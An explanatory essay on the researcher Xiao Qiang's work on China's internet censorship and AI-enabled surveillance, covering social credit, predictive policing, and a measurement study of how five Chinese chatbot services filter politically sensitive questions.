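# Xiao Qiang on AI, surveillance and censorship in China

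## Xiao Qiang's work and his changing view of the Chinese internet

Xiao Qiang (萧强) is a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley's School of Information and the founder and editor-in-chief of China Digital Times, a bilingual website that archives and translates material censored in China. He writes and testifies about how the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) watches and censors the internet, and about what artificial intelligence (AI) adds to that control. His central claim is that data and AI are turning China into a "digital totalitarian state" and that the model is spreading abroad. Before that, he had expected for years that the internet would loosen the Party's hold.

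Xiao studied physics at the University of Science and Technology of China and began a doctorate in astrophysics at the University of Notre Dame in 1986, according to the biography in SASE's lecture notice *Rising Digital Authoritarianism in China and Its Impact on the World*. He abandoned the doctorate in June 1989 after watching on television as soldiers opened fire on demonstrators in Beijing, his home city, he told a Senate hearing thirty years later. His testimony, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Rule by Fear* (2020), describes how he took the first flight back and spent two months contacting people in hiding, dodging the police and giving donations from abroad to victims and their families. From 1991 to 2002 he ran Human Rights in China, based in New York. He has taught at Berkeley since 2003 and directs its Counter-Power Lab, which ChinaFile describes as a group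 of faculty and students working on digital media, counter-censorship technology and cyberactivism.

### What China Digital Times collects

Most accounts date the site to 2003, though Xiao once gave autumn 2004. Much of its archive is material that somebody tried to remove. The staff track posts deleted from Weibo, the Chinese counterpart of Twitter, work out which search terms Weibo blocks, and publish leaked censorship orders. Officials often give these orders to website editors by word of mouth, and journalists then leak them. In *Access to Information in the People's Republic of China*, a statement for a US congressional commission, Xiao (2017) counted over 2,700 orders issued between 2004 and 2017 and over 2,500 banned search terms, 157 of them about the Tiananmen massacre. His lab also measured blocking directly and listed 1,382 of the world's 10,000 most visited websites as blocked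 in China.

The site also records the puns and allusions that help Chinese internet users get past keyword filters. The best known is the grass-mud horse, an imaginary animal resembling an alpaca. Xiao explained in *The grass-mud horse, online censorship, and China's national identity* (2012) that its Mandarin name differs only in tone from an obscene insult.

Xiao (2014), in *Fear and Anger on the Chinese Internet*, used this material to qualify a well-known 2012 finding by the Harvard political scientist Gary King that censors delete calls for collective action but leave simple criticism alone. Xiao agreed about collective action, but listed other subjects that the orders and deletions covered: unflattering information about top leaders and their families, doubts about the legitimacy of the system, the inner workings of the police, the army and the censorship itself, the names of opposition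 figures and movements, news that departed from the Party's version, and historical events such as the Great Famine and the crackdown of 1989. Both findings can hold. The orders are very good evidence of which subjects someone in authority thought worth a special instruction, but they cannot show what share of critical posts disappears, because the archive gathers deleted and endangered material rather than a sample of everything people write.

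The archive also depends on people willing to leak. In 2014 Xiao counted over 2,600 orders from a decade, or about 260 a year. By 2017 the total was over 2,700. The figures are round, but growth had clearly slowed. Since Xiao describes control tightening over the same years, it is more likely that fewer orders leaked than that fewer were issued.

Police systems are harder still to observe. Anyone can see that a post has vanished or that a search returns nothing, but outsiders can't see what a police database holds or how officers use it. One of Xiao's examples is Ruan Xiaohuan, a cybersecurity specialist who wrote an anonymous blog called ProgramThink from 2009. Ruan explained to readers how to get around censorship and dared the authorities to catch him. Shanghai police arrested him in 2021, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison. Xiao's testimony covers the blog, the arrest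 and the sentence, but not how the police found Ruan after twelve years. Xiao often has to rely on other people's reporting about surveillance and big data. The notes to the opening pages of his 2019 essay, *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, cite outlets such as the BBC, Wired and Reuters.

### Advocacy and funding

Xiao is openly an advocate as well as a researcher. In 2011 he urged the US government to put more money into projects that monitor censorship, archive censored content and develop counter-censorship technology, as his own site and lab do. In 2024 he asked members of Congress to nominate Ruan and another Chinese dissident for the Nobel Peace Prize.

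The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), an American grant-making body, has supported China Digital Times since the site was incorporated in 2013 and other projects of Xiao's since 2005, according to NED's *China Digital Times provides crucial insight and information about China*. NED also publishes the *Journal of Democracy*, which ran Xiao's essays of 2011 and 2019 and, in its Portuguese edition, his *A Batalha pela Internet* (2012). In 2025 NED gave the site its Democracy Award. Xiao's acceptance speech, printed in NED's *China Digital Times* (2025), was about preserving collective memory against erasure.

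Congress directly appropriates 95% of the National Endowment for Democracy's budget, according to the endowment's *Statement on NED's Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions*. When the endowment lost access to that money, it suspended support for nearly 2,000 partners. The German broadcaster DW named China Digital Times among the groups affected in its Chinese-language report *马斯克政府效率部切断资金 多个聚焦中国人权NGO受影响* (2025). The reporter Laurie Chen noted that Beijing has long accused Washington of using the endowment to foment "colour revolutions" in China.

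The funding and advocacy don't make a leaked order false, and outsiders can often compare an order with what then disappeared from Chinese websites. Nobody can check Xiao's forecasts and choice of words in the same way, so the funding and advocacy matter more there.

### How the controls work

Internet traffic between China and the rest of the world runs through a limited number of fibre-optic cables. At a 2011 hearing where Xiao also testified, the trade lawyer Gilbert Kaplan described how he understood the filtering there to work (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *China's Censorship of the Internet and Social Media*, 2012). Devices at each entry point copy the data packets going in and out and send the copies to computers for inspection. The computers can block a whole domain name, a server's numerical address, or the address of a single page. The system also looks for circumvention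 tools, software such as a virtual private network (VPN) that lets a user reach blocked sites. One method is active probing, in which the filter contacts a suspicious server and checks the response.

Within China, the law holds companies responsible for what their users post. Xiao describes the main steps in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*. Rules from December 2012 required people to give internet providers their real names when they registered a social media account or went online by mobile phone, and gave companies a larger role in removing and reporting posts. In 2013 China's highest court and prosecutors authorised prison terms of up to three years for defamatory rumours that more than 500 people had reposted or 5,000 had viewed. The cybersecurity law of 2016 requires companies to monitor their own networks, censor prohibited content and give investigators information on request. Since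 June 2017 every site, app or account that distributes news has needed a government licence.

Xiao told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that Weibo, with over 250 million users in 2011, employed hundreds of people to monitor content and sent them updated guidelines every hour. State media reported in 2013 that the government had hired more than two million "microblog monitors", who report posts to censors but cannot delete them. Automated censorship now also reaches private conversations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that a user of the messaging app WeChat joked to a colleague about a remark on immortality by China's leader, Xi Jinping. The message disappeared from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

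Officials also organise, and often pay, people to praise government policy and attack critics online, frequently under false identities. Internet users call these commentators the Fifty Cent Party. In 2015 an anonymous Twitter user leaked the emails of propaganda officials, including those of a Communist Youth League branch for Shanghai's universities and a local internet office in Jiangxi province. Xiao concluded from them that the League had mobilised over ten million students for "online public opinion struggle". The emails are strong evidence that the practice exists, but the evidence for the national total is weaker, because Xiao does not identify the document it comes from and a student on a list of volunteers may have posted very little.

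The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) centrally regulates and censors the Chinese internet, and reports to a Party commission that Xi leads. Xiao described the agency at a July 2024 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, which published the transcript as *The Great Firewall and the CPP's Export of Its Techno-Authoritarian Surveillance State* (2024). The transcript's dates need some care. It quotes Xiao as saying that the CAC had directly managed the Great Firewall "since 2008", but the encyclopedia entry *Cyberspace Administration of China* dates the agency's founding to May 2011. He may have meant 2018, the year the commission took its present form. A committee member summarising Xiao also gave the year Xi came to power as 2001 instead of 2012.

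In the same testimony, Xiao distinguished two meanings of "Great Firewall". In the narrow sense, it is the filter that blocks foreign sites, made up of hardware, software and institutions. He gave its official name as the State Data Cross-Border Security Gateway. MeriTalk used the same name in its report of the hearing, which is not independent confirmation. In the broad sense, the term covers all of China's online censorship, including the work of platforms and commentators. Nat Kretchun of the Open Technology Fund, which uses money from Congress to fund circumvention tools, told the committee that most Chinese citizens never run into the filter because domestic platforms give them little reason to look beyond. They can still be subject to censorship on those platforms, which is part of the firewall in the broad sense.

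### From a losing battle to "The Emperor Got AI"

Xiao's early forecasts were confident. In 2005 he told readers of the Asian Wall Street Journal that China's censors faced a losing battle, according to Global Voices' *China* (2005). In testimony from his years as a journalism teacher, carried by China Digital Times in an Asia Times report, he estimated that 10 to 50 million Chinese users engaged in political criticism and that the number was growing.

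Xiao (2011) stated this view most fully in *Liberation Technology: The Battle for the Chinese Internet*, an April essay that described a contest of "domination and resistance". He granted that China had the most extensive and advanced online censorship in the world, but said that technically skilled users were carrying information through the firewall, local grievances were becoming national events, and prominent bloggers were setting the agenda for the news. Over time, he argued, online activism weakened the values that made people comply. In November he went further and told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that a new generation with liberal and democratic values, connected through the internet, "will certainly change China's future course".

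Rebecca MacKinnon took a darker view in "Liberation Technology: China's 'Networked Authoritarianism'" (2011), published in the same issue as Xiao's essay. She argued that the regime had adapted deftly to the internet and become a model for Iran and Russia. She and Xiao were describing the same system, but they disagreed about whether the regime or internet users would learn faster.

By 2014 the government had begun arresting well-known online commentators and broadcasting their confessions on television. Xiao still thought censorship made people "angry, but not afraid", because the number of deleted Weibo posts on forbidden topics was rising and the use of circumvention tools was growing rapidly. The deletions are ambiguous evidence, since they rise when people grow bolder and also when censors work harder.

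In his 2017 statement, the midpoint of this change in view, Xiao reported "a clear decline" in the lively discussion of social causes that had once filled Chinese microblogs, and blamed four years of stricter control. He still called digital activism a vital driver of change, and pointed to the new use of "Zhao", the surname of a landlord family in a story by the writer Lu Xun, as a sly name for anyone inside the power structure. But he was no longer as certain as he had been in 2011, and wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the government could keep up its control in the long run.

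In 2018, Xiao used a new term in the Washington Post, calling China's use of data in government "a digital totalitarian state", according to an MIT Technology Review article by Christina Larson that Democracy Digest excerpted. The term is stronger than the more common "digital authoritarianism", which means an undemocratic government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and steer its population. An authoritarian government can do all that and still leave people alone while they keep out of politics. A digital totalitarian state, in Xiao's sense, uses data and AI to reach into all of social life, not only organised opposition. This is consistent with the older meaning of "totalitarian". The historian Robert Conquest, quoted in RealClearBooks' *Life in China's Surveillance State* (2019), defined a totalitarian state as one that recognises no limits to its authority "in any sphere of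 public or private life" and extends that authority as far as it can.

Conquest's definition depends partly on what a state seeks, and a state can seek total reach without having it. Laws and official plans are enough to show that ambition, but showing that the system works requires evidence of what officials can actually see and do, the kind of evidence Xiao's archive supplies least. Xiao also doesn't keep the two terms separate. In a short 2019 statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he described China as becoming a surveillance state, referred to its "digital totalitarian interests" and called it the most powerful authoritarian state in the world.

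In the abstract of a lecture that spring, the University of Notre Dame's *The Rise of a “Brave New China”* (2019), Xiao gave two reasons for the change in outlook. Xi had intensified the crackdown on online speech since 2012, and biometrics, big data and AI were adding to the state's power. In the Senate, Xiao criticised Western politicians for believing that a richer middle class and the internet would turn China into a democracy. Eight years earlier, he had been close to believing this about the internet himself.

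In 2024 Xiao described the history of the Chinese internet to the House Select Committee on the CCP in terms of Star Wars. He called the years when online expression flourished "A New Hope" and Xi's rule "The Empire Strikes Back". The next episode should have been "Return of the Jedi", he said, but he called it "The Emperor Got AI" because, he argued, AI relies on centralised masses of data and so tends to favour centralised, autocratic governments. In 2011 he had thought the technology of the day favoured users.

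His view of those users has changed much less. At the same hearing he described a post that had spread widely in China before censors deleted it, about a People's Daily that people do not read and people's courts where people see no justice. He treated such jokes as common knowledge among the Chinese public, much as he had in 2011. A deleted post shows that the joke found readers and that censors objected to it, but an archive of deleted posts cannot measure how many people share the joke's view of the Party.

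## Digital surveillance as a system of political control

Xiao set out his idea of a digital totalitarian state most fully in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2019. He argues that laws strip internet users of anonymity and give the state access to companies' data, which officials combine with camera footage, police files and other government records. In his account, the combined data helps officials anticipate protests and surges of public opinion, so they can act before any opposition has formed.

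Xiao supported the legal step with real-name registration, the 2013 ruling on widely shared rumours and the 2016 cybersecurity law. He noted that courts can also jail people for posts that organise protests. The cybersecurity law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to keep personal data inside China. Regulators also press companies directly, and summoned internet firms to 2,003 disciplinary meetings in 2017, up from 678 in 2016.

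He then described the data the state was collecting. A video programme called Sharp Eyes aimed to cover "100 percent" of certain kinds of public space by 2020. Officials in Anhui province had gathered 70,000 voice samples by 2015, and in 2017 the police ministry and the company iFlytek began testing software that picks out particular voices on phone calls. The national DNA database held 54 million records, with a target of about 100 million by 2020. In Xinjiang, the western region home to the largely Muslim Uyghur minority, guidelines from 2017 required DNA from every resident aged 12 to 65. Xiao thought police methods in Xinjiang might foreshadow those in the rest of the country.

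Xiao's later claims have less evidence behind them. The laws are public, and journalists and human rights groups had documented much of the data collection. On prediction, Xiao wrote that officials "can" use big data to anticipate protests and that AI "might" help, but he gave no example of a protest that police had forecast. He also hedged his conclusion, writing that China was on its way to a "responsive tyranny", "perhaps even" a digital totalitarian state. In his notes, he credits both phrases to the Economist, which had used "digital totalitarian state" in a headline in December 2016.

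China's leaders wanted to use AI to predict threats to social order. In 2017 the retiring security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, on this use of AI, according to *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017).

### Collecting data, joining it and acting on it

Xiao's essay conflates collecting data, combining it and acting on it, but a police force can be good at one of these and poor at another.

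Collection is the most advanced of them, although even the number of cameras is uncertain. Xiao counted 176 million in 2017. A Party magazine reported 20 million that year, according to *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The larger figure probably includes private cameras, which police cannot necessarily watch. There is still no official total, and outside estimates run to hundreds of millions.

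Joining the data is harder. Human Rights Watch described a "Police Cloud" that combines records of where people have been and with whom. It can show police who travels together, or flag a person with a local address who keeps checking into a local hotel. By 2019 police in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, had a citywide network covering number plates, phone numbers, faces and social media, according to The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019).

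Such networks often don't extend beyond a single city. Weber (2025) explains in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that cities and provinces bought their systems from different firms, and police software often doesn't work with other services even in the same city. Two regional schemes, around Beijing and Shanghai, now share data across provincial borders. About 283 million people, a fifth of China's population, live in those regions. Information from Tibet, however, still reaches Beijing through layers of officials. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) conclude that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They regard AI as a workaround for that problem that may create new vulnerabilities.

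Police act on the data through predictive policing, which uses data to guess who will cause trouble, or where. The most detailed account is a 2022 New York Times investigation, reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *An Invisible Cage*. The reporters read more than 100 procurement documents, in which the targets were lists of "key persons", such as drug users, people with mental illness, political agitators and petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. Police often write the alert rules themselves. One product let them request a warning whenever four people with a history of protest entered the same park. Such software alerts police when people they already suspect do something they already consider suspicious, rather than discovering that a protest is coming.

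Police in Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, went further in 2022 by buying software from the camera maker Hikvision that scores how likely petitioners are to travel to Beijing, based on their family relationships, past trips and personal misfortunes. Even for this system, the procurement document left the training of machine-learning models for later. The Times called the new technologies "largely unproven".

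Police may not need a good forecast to stop people who are already on a list. An Associated Press investigation, reposted by Voice for Tibet as *US tech companies enabled the surveillance and detention of hundreds of thousands*, describes the Yang family in rural China. More than a dozen cameras surround the family's house, and the government receives their train bookings and messages. The family tried to go to Beijing 20 times in a few years, but masked men seized them, often before they set off.

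Errors in surveillance software do not necessarily protect people from it. In Xinjiang, early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, software that helped police decide whom to watch and arrest, wrongly labelled some people "high risk". Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow it anyway.

### An illustration: a planned protest

This case is invented, but its parts resemble systems that researchers and journalists have documented. Thirty families in a provincial city have paid for flats that the developer never finished. They agree in a chat group to gather outside the city government's offices on Monday morning.

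The authorities collect information about the group through software that scans its messages and flags some of them, phones that reveal their owners' locations, and cameras that record faces and number plates. A grid worker, a paid monitor responsible for a few blocks of the neighbourhood, also hears about the plan from a resident and reports it through an app. AI makes the messages and pictures searchable, but the grid worker's report gives the clearest account of the plan.

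A police platform matches the phone numbers to identity cards and shows that two of the families petitioned in Beijing last year. An officer has put both on the list of key persons. The platform has no records on the other 28 families because the housing office keeps its complaints in a separate database.

**Acting.** An alert reaches a duty officer, who takes it seriously because it concerns a protest. On Sunday evening, officers visit the two families and warn them to stay at home. A human moderator reviews the ambiguous messages and deletes several. Some of the other families still turn up on Monday. Camera software detects the crowd and sounds an alarm, and a commander decides how many officers to send.

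The grid workers are real, and China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes patents for AI systems that would use their reports. Ryan and colleagues found the crowd alarm in a 2023 procurement document for Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district. The Carnegie Endowment describes how posts are deleted, with AI doing the first scan and people judging the unclear cases.

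Xiao has since called the goal of Chinese surveillance "state control at machine speed", according to NED's summary of an event where he spoke. In a case like this one, the matching and alerts run at machine speed, but the visits on Sunday evening depend on how many officers the local station can spare.

### The Social Credit System

Xiao's claim about data integration has held up worst of those in his essay. He wrote that the authorities were building a nationwide Social Credit System to "assess the conduct of every person in the country". He had an official basis for this, since in 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a system that "covers the entire society", and by mid-2017 more than thirty government bodies had supplied 400 datasets. Xiao added that such systems give citizens a comprehensive score for their finances and personal behaviour, citing a scheme run by the technology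 company Alibaba. He reported that, because of poor scores, more than 11 million people had faced limits on buying air tickets and 4.25 million on buying high-speed rail tickets.

No such national social credit score exists. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* describes "a fragmented collection of different systems" that share little beyond the aim of making people and companies obey laws and regulations. Planners never meant to integrate them fully. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reported that private technology firms had no part in developing the official system, and that it was the least digitised of the state's technology-driven schemes. Alibaba created Sesame Credit on its own initiative, so that scheme was a poor guide to what the government was building.

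The official project grew partly out of a commercial problem. The Wire China (2023) traces it to a time of corporate scandals, chains of unpaid debt and weak law enforcement, when an entrepreneur wrote to the premier proposing a personal credit system.

Some local governments scored their residents. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, describes a study of a north-eastern city of one million people that the researchers call Meritown. They analysed the city's 2019 scoring rules and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Pilots elsewhere varied widely. Shanghai's police added offences by dog owners to the city's pilot in 2017, and Beijing added bad manners on public transport to its own in 2019, according to International Intrigue's *China's new social credit rules just dropped*.

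The government still wants a more uniform system, but progress is slow. A national law was being prepared in 2021, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed it as not enacted in January 2026. The consultancy MS Advisory reports that there is no unified score for individuals and that work in 2026 has focused on companies.

Part of Xiao's account holds up. Samantha Hoffman, a specialist on Chinese state security, told a House committee in 2019 that the system was "really about integrating data". Each person or company gets a code that officials can use to look up records in central and provincial databases. The Scholar's Stage's *It Is Not Like That Black Mirror Episode* reprints the exchange, in which Hoffman also warned that rivalry between officials could hinder integration. The blacklists were also real, and they must account for the travel bans, since there was no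 national score. Xiao reported that people might get no notice of being listed and had no easy way to appeal, which is a serious objection to the system with or without a score.

Scholars who reject the popular picture of social credit still see harm in Chinese surveillance. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls the score "more bogeyman than reality" and would rather people worried about more invasive practices. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum, in *Untrustworthy*, points out that China has no independent courts or free media to slow the government's experiments with technology. Xiao's sections on cameras, DNA and Xinjiang were a better guide to later developments than his section on social credit.

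### Informers, police officers and machines

The political scientist Minxin Pei doubts that technology is what keeps the Party in control. In *Foreign Affairs* in February 2024, Pei argued that over eight decades the Party had built a network of millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid. Pei wrote that "these men and women, more than cameras or artificial intelligence," have let Beijing suppress dissent. The network needs so many people partly because the Party keeps several rival security agencies, so that no single one controls what the leaders know. If Pei is right, digital tools strengthen a police state that worked without them, and Xiao overstates their importance.

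Weber answered in October 2025 that AI is taking over these tasks. He accepts much of Pei's description of the present, including that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. Surveillance, he says, has so far lacked "limbs", so it can block a train ticket but cannot visit a dissident. He expects drones, driverless cars and humanoid robots to fill this gap. He also thinks cameras and AI give the leadership a separate source of information that local officials have had no chance to distort, which would make rival agencies less necessary.

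Weber's examples are recent. In March 2025, police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin. That month Lenovo launched a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Its first users were the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang. But many of his most alarming passages describe hypothetical scenarios, such as a car that locks its doors and drives a dissident to the police station. Chinese robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, and the police have a maxim about "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

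Pei's argument is stronger for the present, though Weber could still prove right about robots in ten years. The newest projects suggest that the two kinds of surveillance may grow together. Several of the patents that China Media Project collected depend on grid workers. Huawei filed one for software that pinpoints where a grid worker took a photograph, and a research unit under the Jiangxi provincial government proposed predicting incidents from data that grid workers upload. AI makes an informer's report easier to find and compare with others, which gives officials a reason to keep the informers.

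### Two crowds the police did not stop

Thousands of people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns in November 2022. A fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, had killed ten people on 24 November, and protesters believed that lockdown measures were partly to blame. Weber notes that the largest protests took place in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from Ürümqi. Police there were caught out despite having a surveillance system called the "Public Security Brain". According to a 2019 report in a local Party newspaper, the system had more than 700,000 detectors and sensors and was meant to shift police work from responding to emergencies towards managing risks.

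The police did much better afterwards. Ryan and colleagues report that they traced protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Police could identify people who had been in a street the night before by searching existing records, but to forecast the protest they would have needed to know how people across the country would react to a fire, and most of those people were probably not on any watchlist.

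The second crowd gathered for a harmless fad rather than a protest. In autumn 2024, students in Zhengzhou began cycling 65 kilometres through the night to the old city of Kaifeng to eat dumplings. Tens of thousands eventually joined in, many with national flags on rented bicycles. In early November, with the highway clogged, the authorities abruptly stopped the rides. Weber considers this another failure of prediction, because officials had watched the rides for weeks and were still shocked by how popular they became. Zhengzhou's police had had their joined-up network since at least 2019, so they hardly lacked data. Officials misjudged how fast the fad would grow, which better cameras would not have done much to prevent.

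Two cases are too few to give a success rate. Outsiders hear more about crowds that gathered than about those police prevented, so any list of known events makes prediction look worse than it is. Surveillance can also deter people without predicting anything. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, says in The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025) that surveillance can work without being very accurate, as long as people believe someone is watching. That belief may explain much of the quiet in ordinary years, but it was not enough to prevent the protests of November 2022.

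### How far the newer systems have spread

ASPI's report, published in December 2025, describes the use of AI in China's streets, courts and prisons. Pudong's "City Brain" tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations, and in 2021 drew on at least 290,000 cameras. A Shanghai case-handling system reviews evidence for prosecutors and can recommend sentences, but defence lawyers cannot examine the underlying model. One prison in Guangzhou uses facial recognition to flag inmates who look angry. The courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024, a conviction rate of 99.7%, so AI is more likely to speed cases up than to change many verdicts.

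Xiao discussed the report with Yeung in CNN's *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* on 4 December 2025, saying, "Many of the government's intentions and policies are now becoming a reality." He acknowledged that the technology can prevent crime and make cities much safer, but said that under China's political system the authorities also use it for political persecution. He saw the report as a sign that officials in the rest of the country would use such systems "as soon as the digital infrastructure is ready".

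The same article cautions that these uses are "not yet a nationwide standard". Big cities such as Beijing and Shanghai are trying things that smaller cities and rural provinces cannot yet do. Ryan and colleagues add that adoption varies by region, that generative AI is still at an early stage in these networks, and that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate. They did not check the claims in their Chinese sources in detail. One came from the police of Weiyuan County, Gansu province, who announced in February 2025 that they were using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to analyse suspects' movements. The announcement shows that enthusiasm has reached well beyond Shanghai, but it does not show whether the system helps police catch suspects.

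Xiao's "as soon as" also makes infrastructure sound like the only obstacle to social credit, which stalled for other reasons, including disagreement over its purpose.

State media are more confident. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article by Ji Jing of the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main driver of growing safety. A national fall in crime does not by itself show that AI was responsible, and it is not evidence of how police treat dissidents. Procurement records are more useful on that subject. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, that used more than 300,000 of these records to examine surveillance in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Purchases on that scale are good evidence of what the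 authorities want to watch, though contracts do not show how well the equipment works.

Prediction remains the least developed part of this surveillance. One system, described in a patent from a university in Chongqing, would rate petitioners as high risk if, among other things, they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month or had not left home for a week. China Media Project leaves open whether such systems will ever be fully deployed. Leaked documents show that Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall's filtering, is developing AI to estimate people's "political risk" before they have taken any public action, according to Human Rights in China (2026). That is very close to what Xiao warned about in 2019. Tibetan Review's *Chinese company developing AI-powered technology to predict potential dissidents* (2026) reports that the work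 appears to be at the research stage. Barnes's *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (2026) reports that the company struggled to develop the technology while US restrictions were in place.

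## Censorship that uses language models, and censorship inside them

Chinese censors, like the police, face far more material than people can read. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can generate and classify language, so they can process much of this material for the censors. But LLMs also answer questions, which gives the Party a new kind of text to censor, and they are trained on text that the Party has already shaped.

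If someone posts the question "Is China an autocracy?" on Weibo, an LLM used by the censors could label it political and pass it to a human moderator. If someone types it into a Chinese chatbot, the company's filters may block the question or erase the answer. A model trained on enough Chinese state media may reply that China is a democracy, even with no filter in place. That model may come from an American company that never meant to censor anything.

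### Sorting posts for the censors

The best-known evidence that someone in China wants to use LLMs to sort posts is a dataset from an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the dataset, and the technology site TechCrunch described it in March 2025. It contains about 133,000 items and takes up 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Its subjects include official corruption, rural poverty, Taiwan and the armed forces.

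Each item comes with the same instruction, which tells an LLM to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and put the text into one of 38 categories. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), based on a small part of the data, reports that the categories run from sport and culture to politics. Military affairs, current affairs and "social developments", which covers emergencies, social problems and disputes over livelihoods, have the highest priority. Taiwan's political situation is the only specific example in any category. An LLM with these instructions can judge what an article is about even if the article contains none of the words on a keyword filter's list.

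In a remark to TechCrunch, Xiao called the dataset "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use LLMs to improve repression (reported in Parvez, 2025, *Leaked AI Dataset Reveals China's Censorship Ambitions*). He also expected a model trained this way to "significantly improve" censorship by making it more efficient and finer-grained.

He was right to say "would", because the dataset doesn't show that anyone used the system or deleted a post because of it. Nobody has identified who built it. China Media Project could not confirm that the source was Baidu, or tell whether a company or a regulator had drawn up the categories. The purpose stated in the prompt is "public opinion monitoring services", a commercial industry that tracks online discussion for paying clients. In 2013, 57% of those clients were local governments, and others were corporate brands. Monitoring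 often leads to deletion, but the items also include a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers, which no censor would want to remove. The dataset is good evidence of interest in automated monitoring, but weaker evidence that a censorship system was in operation.

Ryan and colleagues found that the Party has created market mechanisms to encourage private firms to develop AI censorship technology, which makes it cheaper for other companies to obey censorship rules.

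### What the law asks of a chatbot

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, hold providers responsible for what their models write, as "producers of online information content". A social media company can delete a post after somebody has written it, but a chatbot writes its text only when a user asks for it, and the company can't know in advance what the text will be.

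The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and block content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with regulators.

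TC260, a national standards committee, supplied the technical details in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies may not train on any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", and they must filter what remains with keywords, classification models and manual checks. They also may not train on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, and they must check what users type "during all conversations". Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business, which both had to comply with the standard, helped draft it.

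The authorities enforce the rules. In one three-month period they took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content they considered illegal or harmful, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). Wang (2026) notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that amendments to the Cybersecurity Law raised the penalties for violations from January 2026.

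### Five chatbots and 80 questions

A company can train its model to decline or deflect certain questions, which is called trained refusal. It can also use a filter outside the model to block a question, a search or an answer, which is called external blocking. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), which Xiao wrote with Ablove, Chandrashekaran and a third colleague, measures external blocking at five Chinese services. It is Xiao's most direct measurement of censorship in AI systems.

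Three experts on Chinese information controls helped choose 80 questions likely to provoke censorship. The researchers wrote each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, making 240 versions. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, they asked every service each version five times, in a new chat each time and with web search switched on. They compared the text on the screen with the data the service's server had sent. This let them distinguish filtering from a refusal by the model itself, which can look the same to a user.

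They found filters at three points in a conversation:

- **Input.** A filter checks the question and stops it before the service searches the web or the model starts to answer.
- **Search.** The service looks for web pages to draw on, and a filter ends the conversation before or after the results arrive.
- **Output.** The model starts to answer, a filter detects something sensitive, and the service cuts the answer off or replaces it with a warning.

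In Ablove and colleagues' conference slides, a user asks a chatbot about mass surveillance in China. The question passes the input filter. The service finds pages from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, and the model begins a fairly frank answer that mentions arbitrary detention in Xinjiang. The output filter then blocks the answer, and the user sees only a warning about inappropriate content.

The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once in five tries, and where most of its blocks occurred.

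| Service (company) | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

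All five companies work under the same law, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many versions as Doubao. The rules evidently leave companies a lot of discretion over how cautious to be. The percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the experts picked the questions to trigger the filters.

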